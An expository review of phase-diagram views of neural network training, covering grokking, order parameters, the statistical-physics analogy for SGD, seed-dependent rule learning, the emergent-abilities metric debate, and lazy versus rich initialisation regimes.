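# Phase diagrams of neural network training: how runs settle into different solutions, and the variables that tell them apart

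## What phases, attractors and order parameters mean for a network in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Two networks with the same architecture and the same examples can still end up as quite different functions. One may store the examples much like a lookup table, while the other learns the rule behind them. Some researchers call such outcomes phases, by analogy with ice and steam, and try to map which training conditions lead to which outcome.

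The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct answers on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers it in steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero at each step, so weights stay large only where this reduces the loss enough to offset the pull. The experimenter chooses the hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, before training starts. The seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds can differ.

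Experimenters test what a network has learned on data held back from training. Ordinary test data (also called validation data) come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are of a kind that training left out altogether. They matter when two rules agree on all the ordinary test data. For example, a network trained on short lists of numbers may follow either of two rules that give different answers only on long lists.

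### Modular addition and grokking

Much of this literature relies on one small task. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. There are 9,409 ordered pairs, and a typical experiment trains on a random half of them and holds out the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) presented each number as a bare symbol, so the input did not indicate that 60 is larger than 50. A network can get every training sum right in two ways. It can memorise each answer separately, which leaves its accuracy on the held-out sums no better than chance, or about one in a hundred. It can also generalise by computing something equivalent to the addition rule, and then it gets the held-out sums right as well.

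Power and colleagues noticed that a single run could first fit its training data without generalising, then generalise much later. On division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. They named this late generalisation grokking. They had switched off weight decay for that run to show how late generalisation can begin, and the delay is often far shorter. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a network trained on modular addition with half the pairs held out fitted the training sums in under 300 steps and generalised at about 7,000.

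The amount of data and the weight decay both make a large difference. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table. The set-up is still a standard test bed, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reuses it with the same split of the sums.

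### From molecules to phases

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but for most purposes temperature and pressure, which summarise the motion of all of them, are enough to predict what the air will do. Physicists call this kind of summary coarse-graining. The small transformer in the grokking experiments has roughly 400,000 weights, and researchers hope that a few large-scale variables can likewise describe most of the behaviour that matters.

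A phase is a class of solutions or behaviours that share large-scale properties. A control parameter is a quantity the experimenter sets, such as temperature or pressure for a fluid, or weight decay, initialisation scale or the amount of data for a network. An order parameter is a quantity the experimenter measures to identify which phase the system is in. *Key concepts for phase transitions*, a set of course notes, gives two standard examples: the difference in density between liquid and vapour, and the magnetisation of a magnet. A phase diagram shows which phase training ends in for each setting of the control parameters.

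Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, uses the picture of a ball rolling down a mountain until it comes to rest in a valley. If height stands for loss, the valley is a basin, a region of weight space around a low-loss solution where training tends to stay. An attractor is a solution, or set of solutions, that training moves towards from many starting points. A metastable state lasts a long time even though a better one exists, because a barrier lies between them. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below freezing point until something sets off the ice. A memorising network that will later grok may be in a metastable state, but a long delay could also come from slow progress across a nearly flat region with no barrier.

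Transitions between phases are either first-order or continuous. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, set out the standard argument. Let Φ be the order parameter and d the size of the system. The probability of finding a large system at a given value of Φ is then roughly

p(Φ) ∝ exp(−d · S(Φ)),

where S is a smooth function that does not grow with d. When d is large, nearly all the probability sits at the lowest point of S. Turning a control parameter deforms S smoothly. But suppose S has two separate valleys and one gradually sinks below the other. At the moment their depths cross, the most probable value of Φ jumps, even though S itself has changed only slightly. This is a first-order transition; the two states can coexist near the switching point, and the losing one may survive for a while as a metastable state. In a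 continuous transition there is no second valley waiting at a distance. The existing one shifts or splits, and Φ grows from zero without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does on cooling.

The argument depends on d being large, so a steep curve from one network of one size is weak evidence of a phase transition. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the test that physicists use, varying the size of the system. They used the modulus p as the size and the fraction of the table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter compares the variance of the network's internal activations along the five strongest directions with the variance along all the others. They chose an internal measure because, in their view, test accuracy gives no information about internal structure. They trained 50 seeds at each of ten fractions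 for 13 prime values of p. As p grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activations became sharper and settled near a common fraction, about 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in a finer one. The fluctuations between seeds also kept growing with p, whereas they would have leveled off if the change were merely gradual.

That is decent evidence for a real transition, though Bi and colleagues compared it against only one simple model of gradual change and kept the network size fixed. They could not determine the transition's order. At the two largest primes, one statistic behaved as it would in a first-order transition, but the seeds did not split into the two distinct groups expected when phases coexist.

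### Three senses of "phase"

The literature uses "phase" for three different things. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, use it for a region of hyperparameter space. They distinguish comprehension (the network generalises promptly), grokking (it generalises late), memorisation (it fits only the training data) and confusion (it fails to fit even the training data). Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use it for a region of weight space. In their small network, each region surrounds a particular geometric arrangement of the weights, such as a regular pentagon or hexagon. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a phase is a stretch of training time, such as the "cleanup" phase, when the weights responsible for memorisation disappear.

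The names of the phases overlap as well. Notsawo and colleagues divide a single run into confusion, memorisation and comprehension phases, and Liu and colleagues use the same three names, plus a fourth, for regions of settings. If a phase is a region of settings, it is true that a network in the memorisation phase will not generalise, at least within the length of the experiment. If a phase is a stretch of time, the same claim is false, because every run that groks passes through a memorisation phase first.

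Confusing different senses of "phase transition" has already led to a misreading in print. Rubin and colleagues studied networks trained with added random noise until their statistics stopped changing, and calculated a transition that occurs as the experimenter varies the sample size, the noise or the width of the network. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a moment in training when a small language model's use of words reorganises. They cite the calculation in support and describe its competing states as exchanging stability when "regularization strength or training time increases", but training time is not a control parameter in the calculation. On Hong and Hong's reading, a longer run would carry a network across the transition, but a network already at equilibrium will cross it only if the data, noise or width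 changes.

Chen and colleagues distinguish more carefully between two kinds of transition. In a Bayesian transition, the bulk of the posterior (the probability distribution over the weights given the data) moves from one region of weight space to another as the sample grows. In a dynamical transition, an SGD run changes suddenly as it proceeds. They treat the idea that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one as a hypothesis that needs evidence.

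### The physics dictionary and where it breaks

All of this rests on correspondences between training and statistical physics. The table lists the main ones, following Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

| Network in training | Physical counterpart | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Microscopic state, e.g. the spins in a magnet | Specify the system in full detail |
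| Loss | Energy | Training moves towards low values |
| Noise from random batches | Temperature | Shakes the weights out of shallow basins |
| Flat regions of low loss | High entropy | Many weight settings do about equally well |
| Very large networks | Systems of very many particles | Fluctuations average out |

The entry for temperature comes from a short derivation. An SGD step replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L_B(θ), where η is the learning rate and L_B the loss on a batch of S examples. The batch gradient equals the gradient on the full data plus an error that averages to zero and shrinks as the batch grows. For small η the whole process then behaves approximately like

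dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/S) · C(θ)^½ dW,

in which dW is pure random jitter and the matrix C(θ) describes how strong the gradient noise is in each direction. The ratio η/S plays the part of temperature: doubling the learning rate or halving the batch raises it by the same factor. If C were the same at every point and in every direction, training would eventually reach thermal equilibrium, with the probability of each weight setting proportional to exp(−L/T). A wide region of moderately low loss could then outweigh a narrow one of lower loss, and free energy is the quantity that adds up the two considerations.

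But C changes as the weights move, and it is very uneven across directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, found that in deep networks the rank of C can be as low as 1% of its dimension, so the noise pushes the weights along only a small fraction of the available directions. They proved that SGD minimises an average energy combined with an entropy term, but this energy is generally not the loss the experimenter specified. The distribution of the weights can become steady while the weights themselves keep circulating, which cannot happen in thermal equilibrium.

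Calculations that use the equilibrium formulas have the same problem. In physics, the time to escape a metastable state grows exponentially with barrier height divided by temperature. Mori and colleagues, whose analysis Huang and Deng review, showed that for SGD on a squared-error loss, the logarithm of the loss takes the place of the loss, so the escape rate follows a power law.

Flatness is also an unreliable proxy for entropy. In many networks, multiplying the weights entering a neuron by ten and dividing the weights leaving it by ten changes the curvature of the loss but not the function the network computes. Similarly, two solutions that are far apart in weight space are not necessarily in different phases. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and Ainsworth and colleagues found that separately trained networks often lie in effectively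 the same basin once their neurons are matched up.

The physics of learning is much older than grokking. In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a model of associative memory in which a network of N two-state neurons restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. He estimated that it could hold about 0.14N random patterns, and Thériault notes that the work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes the work that followed. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out the model's phase diagram, with temperature on one axis and patterns per neuron on the other. At low temperature, the memories are the stable states when there are few patterns per neuron, but they become metastable as the number rises and eventually disappear. Elizabeth Gardner calculated the volume of weight settings that let a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, store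 a given number of random patterns, and found that this volume shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight. By 1990 Györgyi had shown that learning can pass through a phase transition from poor to good generalisation (*Machine learning and the physical sciences*, 2019). Later work in the same tradition found that in simple networks that classify random patterns, most solutions are isolated, but efficient algorithms end up in rare regions where solutions are close together, which makes it harder to predict outcomes by counting solutions.

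Current research offers four views of what determines the phase a network ends in. Liu and colleagues argue that the training settings do, with learning rate and weight decay fixing a run's position on a phase diagram. A second view emphasises the variety of the training data, holding that networks memorise when the examples are few or alike and find a general rule when they are varied enough. Chen and colleagues use singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that ranks regions of weight space by free energy and predicts that the posterior will concentrate where free energy is lowest. Finally, the path of training may determine the phase, because a run stays in the basin it happens to enter until noise carries it over the barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the long delay before generalisation to this process.

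## Training runs that differ only in random seed and learn different rules

All four views have to explain why changing only the random seed can produce networks that follow different rules. Experimenters detect this by testing the networks on out-of-distribution inputs for which the rules give different outputs.

### Balanced brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which control how much each position in the text draws on other positions.

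Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: o(n) = c(n), and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

Every valid training string, such as (()()), satisfies both rules, and every invalid one, such as (()))), satisfies neither. The string ))(( has two brackets of each kind, so a network using equal count accepts it, but a network using the nested rule rejects it. Li and colleagues tested every network on 1,000 strings of this kind and counted rejection as correct, so a score of 100% indicates the nested rule and 0% indicates equal count.

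The 270 transformers in the study had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs, from five initialisations and three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation strings, but their out-of-distribution scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%. Twenty-eight scored 90% or more, and three of these rejected every string.

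A third group of 18 networks, which neither rule predicts, scored about 55% because they accepted any OOD string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would fail on half of the invalid training strings, so these networks must have been doing something else on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, since other one-layer networks often scored the same before settling on equal count. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network ended at equal count.

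Depth had a large effect on OOD scores. Of the 66 networks at exactly 0%, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two. The 28 high scorers were split almost evenly between two and three layers. Weight decay moved two-layer networks towards the nested rule but moved one- and three-layer networks towards equal count. The number of heads made no detectable difference. Even within a single setting, changing only the initialisation, or only the order of the data, could shift the OOD score by more than 90 percentage points.

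Li and colleagues conclude that each network follows one rule or another, with no continuum between them. Their one-layer networks support this conclusion, but the deeper ones fit it less well. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 scored above 90%, a little over 20 scored near zero, and well over half scored in between. Some of these may not have finished changing, since networks that reached the nested rule often did so long after they had fitted the training data. The task has since become a test bed, and *Patterning* (2026) reuses a subset of the 270 networks for experiments with altered training data.

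### Two clusters in counting and addition

Fifteen runs per setting are too few to show the shape of a distribution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 250 seeds at each network size on a counting task and 200 on addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and must write out the sequence from the first to the second. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. For addition, the network trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40 digits. It writes the sum in reverse order, with labels that help it line up the digits. In both tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

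None of the smallest addition networks could handle the longer sums. When Zhao and colleagues increased the depth to three layers, or the width to two heads per layer, a cluster of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly, well separated from the failures. They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. As the networks grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose steadily. The most common score stayed low until the networks reached a larger size, then jumped.

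Researchers usually train only one network at each size, which makes a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a jump. Suppose a failed run scores 2%, a successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success q rises with size. The mean score over many seeds is then 2 + 88q per cent. The table gives this mean for five invented sizes, along with two series of scores that someone might get by training a single network at each size.

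| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 3 | 45% | 42% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| 4 | 65% | 59% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean climbs by 13 to 22 points at each step. The first series looks like a sudden breakthrough at size 3, although nothing special happens there. With these numbers, 57% of such series would show exactly one jump from failure to success, at a size that varies from series to series. Nearly all the others would go from success back to failure at least once.

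Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because seed 93 gives unrelated initial weights in a small network and a large one. On the counting task, the scores for seed 93 jumped as the network grew, while those for seed 205 improved almost linearly.

Making a network larger can lower its chance of success. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks at a fixed depth, the mean score across all runs first fell and then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

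They then looked for the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Training such a model from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much. Instead they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training all the weights on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture:

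- With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce answers in the required format.
- With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

With 10% MMLU data, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no failing cluster. The main difference between the clusters is whether a network has learned to answer in the right format, which is a much smaller step than learning the subject matter. Still, the share of exam questions behaves like a control parameter with a middle range in which both outcomes occur, so a phase diagram would have to give the proportion of runs in each phase. Bi and colleagues did not find two distinct groups of seeds when they varied the training fraction in modular addition, so tasks differ in this respect.

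### Runs that keep switching between rules

Some runs never settle on a rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found this in an older task where a network turns English statements into questions. The network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules give the same question for most simple sentences, but for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical question.

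The training questions are consistent with both rules. But the networks also practise copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied the mixture of these statements, training 50 networks with different seeds on each mixture. Some statements had a clause embedded in the middle, like the unicorn sentence, and others had the extra clause at the end. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when no statements had a clause embedded in the middle, and most learned it when statements with these clauses dominated. When the data was mixed, the result depended more on the seed.

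Qin and colleagues also saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured how much its OOD accuracy moved between one checkpoint and the next:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where the sum runs over the checkpoints T. All the runs with a low value had settled at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. Other runs swung back and forth for the whole of training, although their training loss and ordinary test accuracy stayed steady. For a run like that, a final score of 60% mostly reflects the step at which training happened to stop.

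The two clusters are clear in this experiment only if the unstable runs are left out. Leaving runs out can make a result look cleaner than it is, but this filter selects for stability, not extreme scores. It would have kept a run that settled at 60%, but no run did. Instability was most common when the embedded statements had an intermediate variety of sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, networks memorised and were stable. With 5 to 20, many oscillated, and with 50 or more, they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

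Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with 80 seeds and varied network depth. On a mixture with 90% embedded statements, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some went to 0%. The added capacity made each network apply a rule more consistently, but the networks did not all apply the same rule.

### Capabilities that arrive at unpredictable times

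The seed can also determine when a network learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many points in training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one of their four tasks, copying, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply.

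All ten runs at 160 million weights learned to copy, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, some runs could not copy when training ended after 143,000 steps. The successful runs learned to copy at very different times, with larger models learning earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion article, describes one of the largest models. The probability that model gave to the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval.

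To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before each jump with the first one after it. They imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything it needed except the right attention patterns. In the copying task, the model needs both a new pattern that attends to the previous symbol and another that attends to the place in the first string that it has to copy from.

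They tested the explanation on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. They knew the correct attention pattern because they had built the task, and when they biased the attention heads towards it, the long plateau in the loss disappeared. The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, where the number of possible patterns is largest. This fits the idea that training searches among patterns, with each head as a separate attempt. If so, a larger model would find the right pattern sooner and more reliably because it has more heads.

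These failures may differ from those in the bracket task. A bracket network that learned the equal-count rule has already fitted its training data, so further training may change it little, whereas a small Pythia model that cannot copy at the last checkpoint may just need more training. If so, part of the boundary between success and failure would shift with the length of training. The evidence is also limited because Baherwani and colleagues define each task by a single prompt, and they found that a model may learn to handle different prompts for the same task at different times.

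### Whether the clusters come from the scoring

An obvious objection is that the clusters reflect how researchers score the networks. It comes from a debate about emergent abilities, which are abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that harsh scoring produces most of the apparent jumps. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct symbols, then

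accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a 40-symbol answer, increasing p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises accuracy from about 1% to 67%. The formula treats errors as independent, which they are not, but it fitted the data reasonably well. On arithmetic problems, the jumps between GPT-3 models of different sizes disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they used more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under only two all-or-nothing metrics.

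The same arithmetic could create false clusters among seeds. At p = 0.90 a run scores close to zero on a 40-symbol answer, and at p = 0.999 it scores 96%. Runs whose losses form a single broad peak could therefore cluster at both ends of the accuracy scale.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the clusters depended on using accuracy by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst symbol, averaged over the test set. The addition runs still formed two clusters. In the counting task, the failures were more spread out but still formed a visible bump. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with 10% MMLU data, the loss on exam questions also had more than one peak, and a standard statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). With 5% MMLU data, the loss separated groups of weak runs that were indistinguishable by accuracy. The training loss, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the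 80 runs, so the clusters are unlikely to be just a by-product of general variation in training.

The artefact explanation also fits the rule-choice tasks poorly. A network with no preference between accepting and rejecting the odd bracket strings should score near 50%. A score of 0% means the network accepts all of them, which partial progress towards the nested rule would not produce.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps in performance that remain under continuous scoring. On MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer began to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula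 gives an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off despite the leap from 20% to 90%. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the internal mechanism. The attention experiments of Baherwani and colleagues provide direct evidence of such a change, but only for a few elementary tasks.

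Both sides could be right about different quantities. In the invented example above, the average over seeds improves smoothly, even though each run either has the skill or lacks it.

### Small models and partial retraining

The cleanest evidence comes from very small networks. The bracket transformers have between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and the Pythia models have at most 410 million. The Qwen experiment uses larger models, but all 80 runs inherit the same pretrained weights outside the reset layers. The experiment could understate the variation that full retraining would produce, because most of what the models have learned is shared across runs, or overstate it, since some runs may fail only because the short retraining did not repair the damage from the reset.

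In several comparisons of language models, results depended little on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, whose average scores on a set of tasks were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but it was at least 0.16 in a tenth of cases. Three seeds are a weak test for clusters of outcomes. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and a failure on one task may barely change an average over many.

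Seeds may matter mainly near the limit of what a network can learn. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports this pattern in generative models that learn a parity rule from examples. With 4,096 examples and groups of six, two of three runs of one architecture learned the rule after about 100,000 steps, while the third fell short and memorised more of its data. With groups of four, all the runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. The Qwen results are consistent with this pattern, since the runs differed most at 10% exam data and much less at lower and higher percentages.

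Larger models may disagree less across seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured how much next-word predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. Early in training the predictions converge sharply, then diverge sharply. The larger models' predictions then slowly converge again, but the smaller models' never do. Because the measure averages over text, two large models could score well and still follow different rules on the rare sentences where those rules conflict.

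## The view that training settings decide the phase

Differences between seeds were often largest when a network was near the limit of what it could learn. Away from that limit, a few settings chosen before training may determine which kind of solution the network reaches. On this view, a phase is a region of settings that lead to the same kind of solution. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which changing one setting, such as the size of the initial weights, makes a network learn a rule instead of memorising.

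### Parallelograms and the four phases

The map of comprehension, grokking, memorisation and confusion comes from Liu and colleagues, who wanted to know why a network generalises at all. They built a model simple enough to analyse. It represents each number i by an embedding, a list of trainable coordinates E_i. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the result to a small network, the decoder, which has to produce the answer:

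answer = Dec(E_i + E_j).

In ordinary addition, for example, the training data might include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. The decoder learns to output 14 at the point E₆ + E₈. If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same point for 5 + 9, so it correctly outputs 14 for a sum that was not in the training data. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, with 5 and 9 at opposite corners. If the embeddings are scattered at random, E₅ + E₉ is a point where the decoder has not been trained.

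Liu and colleagues turned this into an order parameter, the representation quality index (RQI):

RQI = parallelograms the embeddings form ÷ parallelograms the task allows.

The index is 1 for embeddings evenly spaced on a straight line and close to 0 for random ones. Of two networks trained to add numbers from 0 to 10, the one with an index of 0 got 10% of the held-out sums right, and the one with an index of 0.6 got 90% right.

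The training data can force parallelograms to appear. If the decoder never gives the same output at two different points, any two training sums with the same answer must share a point. These constraints combine, as Liu and colleagues show for the numbers 0 to 5. Training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 forces E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 forces E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂. It follows that E₃ − E₀ = E₅ − E₂, so 0 + 5 and 2 + 3 share a point even though neither is in the training data. Adding 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 leaves an evenly spaced line as the only possible arrangement. Seven of the 21 sums are therefore enough to fix it. (Liu and colleagues count eight, because 2 + 4 appears twice in their list.)

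The same reasoning predicts a critical amount of data. For the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 sums, and the probability that a random training set forces the straight line rises sharply at about 40% of them, or 22 sums. To predict the speed as well, Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with a simpler one that ignores the decoder:

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ_k |E_k|²,

where the average runs over pairs of training sums with equal answers. The embeddings then move like particles joined by springs. The time they need to line up is proportional to 1/(ηλ₃), where η is their learning rate and λ₃ measures the stiffness of the weakest spring that matters. Below the critical amount of data λ₃ is usually zero, so nothing pulls the embeddings into line. Above it, more data make λ₃ larger and the line forms sooner. Trained networks showed the same threshold near 40% and the same trend,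 although the exact number of steps differed from the prediction.

The index works less well in larger models. If the embeddings form a line in one coordinate and are arbitrary in the others, the index is close to zero. The model can still generalise, though, if its decoder has learned to ignore the arbitrary coordinates.

This theory tells us whether a regular arrangement is within reach. The settings then determine whether the embeddings get there, and whether the decoder memorises the training sums first. Liu and colleagues sorted runs by when accuracy passed 90%:

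| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Their first diagram plots the embeddings' learning rate against the decoder's, both from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorised. Those with a very slow decoder and fast embeddings generalised, but late. Networks generalised promptly only when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

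In the other diagrams, Liu and colleagues fixed the learning rate of the embeddings and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the network memorised the training data if weight decay was weak and failed to fit it if weight decay was strong. The grokking region lay between comprehension and memorisation, which led them to regard grokking as a symptom of badly tuned settings.

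The same four regions appeared when the task was to combine permutations, when a transformer learned addition modulo 53, and when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. In the transformer, randomly switching off a large share of the decoder's units during training (dropout) cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. The maps do not match exactly, however. Moderate weight decay sped up generalisation in the transformer but not in the toy model.

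### Lazy and rich training

A second family of maps uses the size of the initial weights. In lazy training, the weights barely move from where they started, and the network fits the data by recombining the random features it began with. In rich training, it builds new features. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out where the border lies for a network with one layer of m hidden neurons:

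f(x) = (1/α) · Σ_k a_k · ReLU(w_k · x).

Here w_k holds the incoming weights of neuron k, a_k is its outgoing weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The incoming weights start with typical size β₂ and the outgoing weights with typical size β₁. These three scales, α, β₁ and β₂, reduce to two numbers once differences in the speed of training are set aside:

κ = β₁β₂/α and κ′ = β₁/β₂.

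The axes of the diagram are the exponents γ and γ′, which describe how κ and κ′ change with the width m, as κ ≈ m^(−γ) and κ′ ≈ m^(−γ′). A larger γ means smaller initial weights, and a larger γ′ means the outgoing weights start smaller relative to the incoming ones.

A rough calculation explains the border. Each neuron contributes about κ to the output, so m neurons can produce at most about mκ = m^(1−γ) while their weights stay near their starting values. With 10,000 neurons and targets of size one, the neurons can produce up to 100 at γ = 0.5, so tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data. At γ = 1.75 they can produce only about 0.001, so the weights have to grow enormously. However, if the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones, they can grow enough on their own while the incoming weights stay near their starting values.

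Luo and colleagues measured how far the incoming weights move during training relative to their initial size, and used this as the order parameter. They proved what happens as the width grows:

- In the linear (lazy) regime, where γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the relative change shrinks to zero.
- In the condensed regime, where γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, it grows without limit, provided that training reaches a low loss.

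In the critical regime, on the border between them, the change stays finite. Of three common ways to choose initial weights, He and LeCun initialisation fall in the linear regime, at γ = γ′ = ½, and Xavier initialisation falls on the border.

The condensed regime is named after condensation, the alignment of many neurons along a few directions. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 neurons to fit four data points. At γ = 0.5, the neurons' directions hardly changed, and the network fitted the points with a jagged curve. At γ = 1.75, the active neurons gathered along a few directions, and the curve was a series of straight segments. Neurons that share a direction compute the same feature up to a constant factor, so a wide condensed network behaves like a much narrower one.

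Why do small initial weights make neurons align? Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, give an answer for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Close to zero, such a function is nearly a straight line, so each neuron simply outputs a_k(w_k · x). The network's total output is also close to zero, which means that the error on each example is almost exactly the missing target y_i. Every neuron then follows the same equations:

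dw_k/dt ≈ a_k z and da_k/dt ≈ w_k · z, with z = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

The vector z depends only on the n training examples. The part of w_k that lies along z grows exponentially, while the rest stays at its tiny initial size. By the time the output is large enough to change the errors, all the neurons point along z or directly away from it. Large initial weights prevent this because the network fits the data before growth along z can outweigh the random starting directions.

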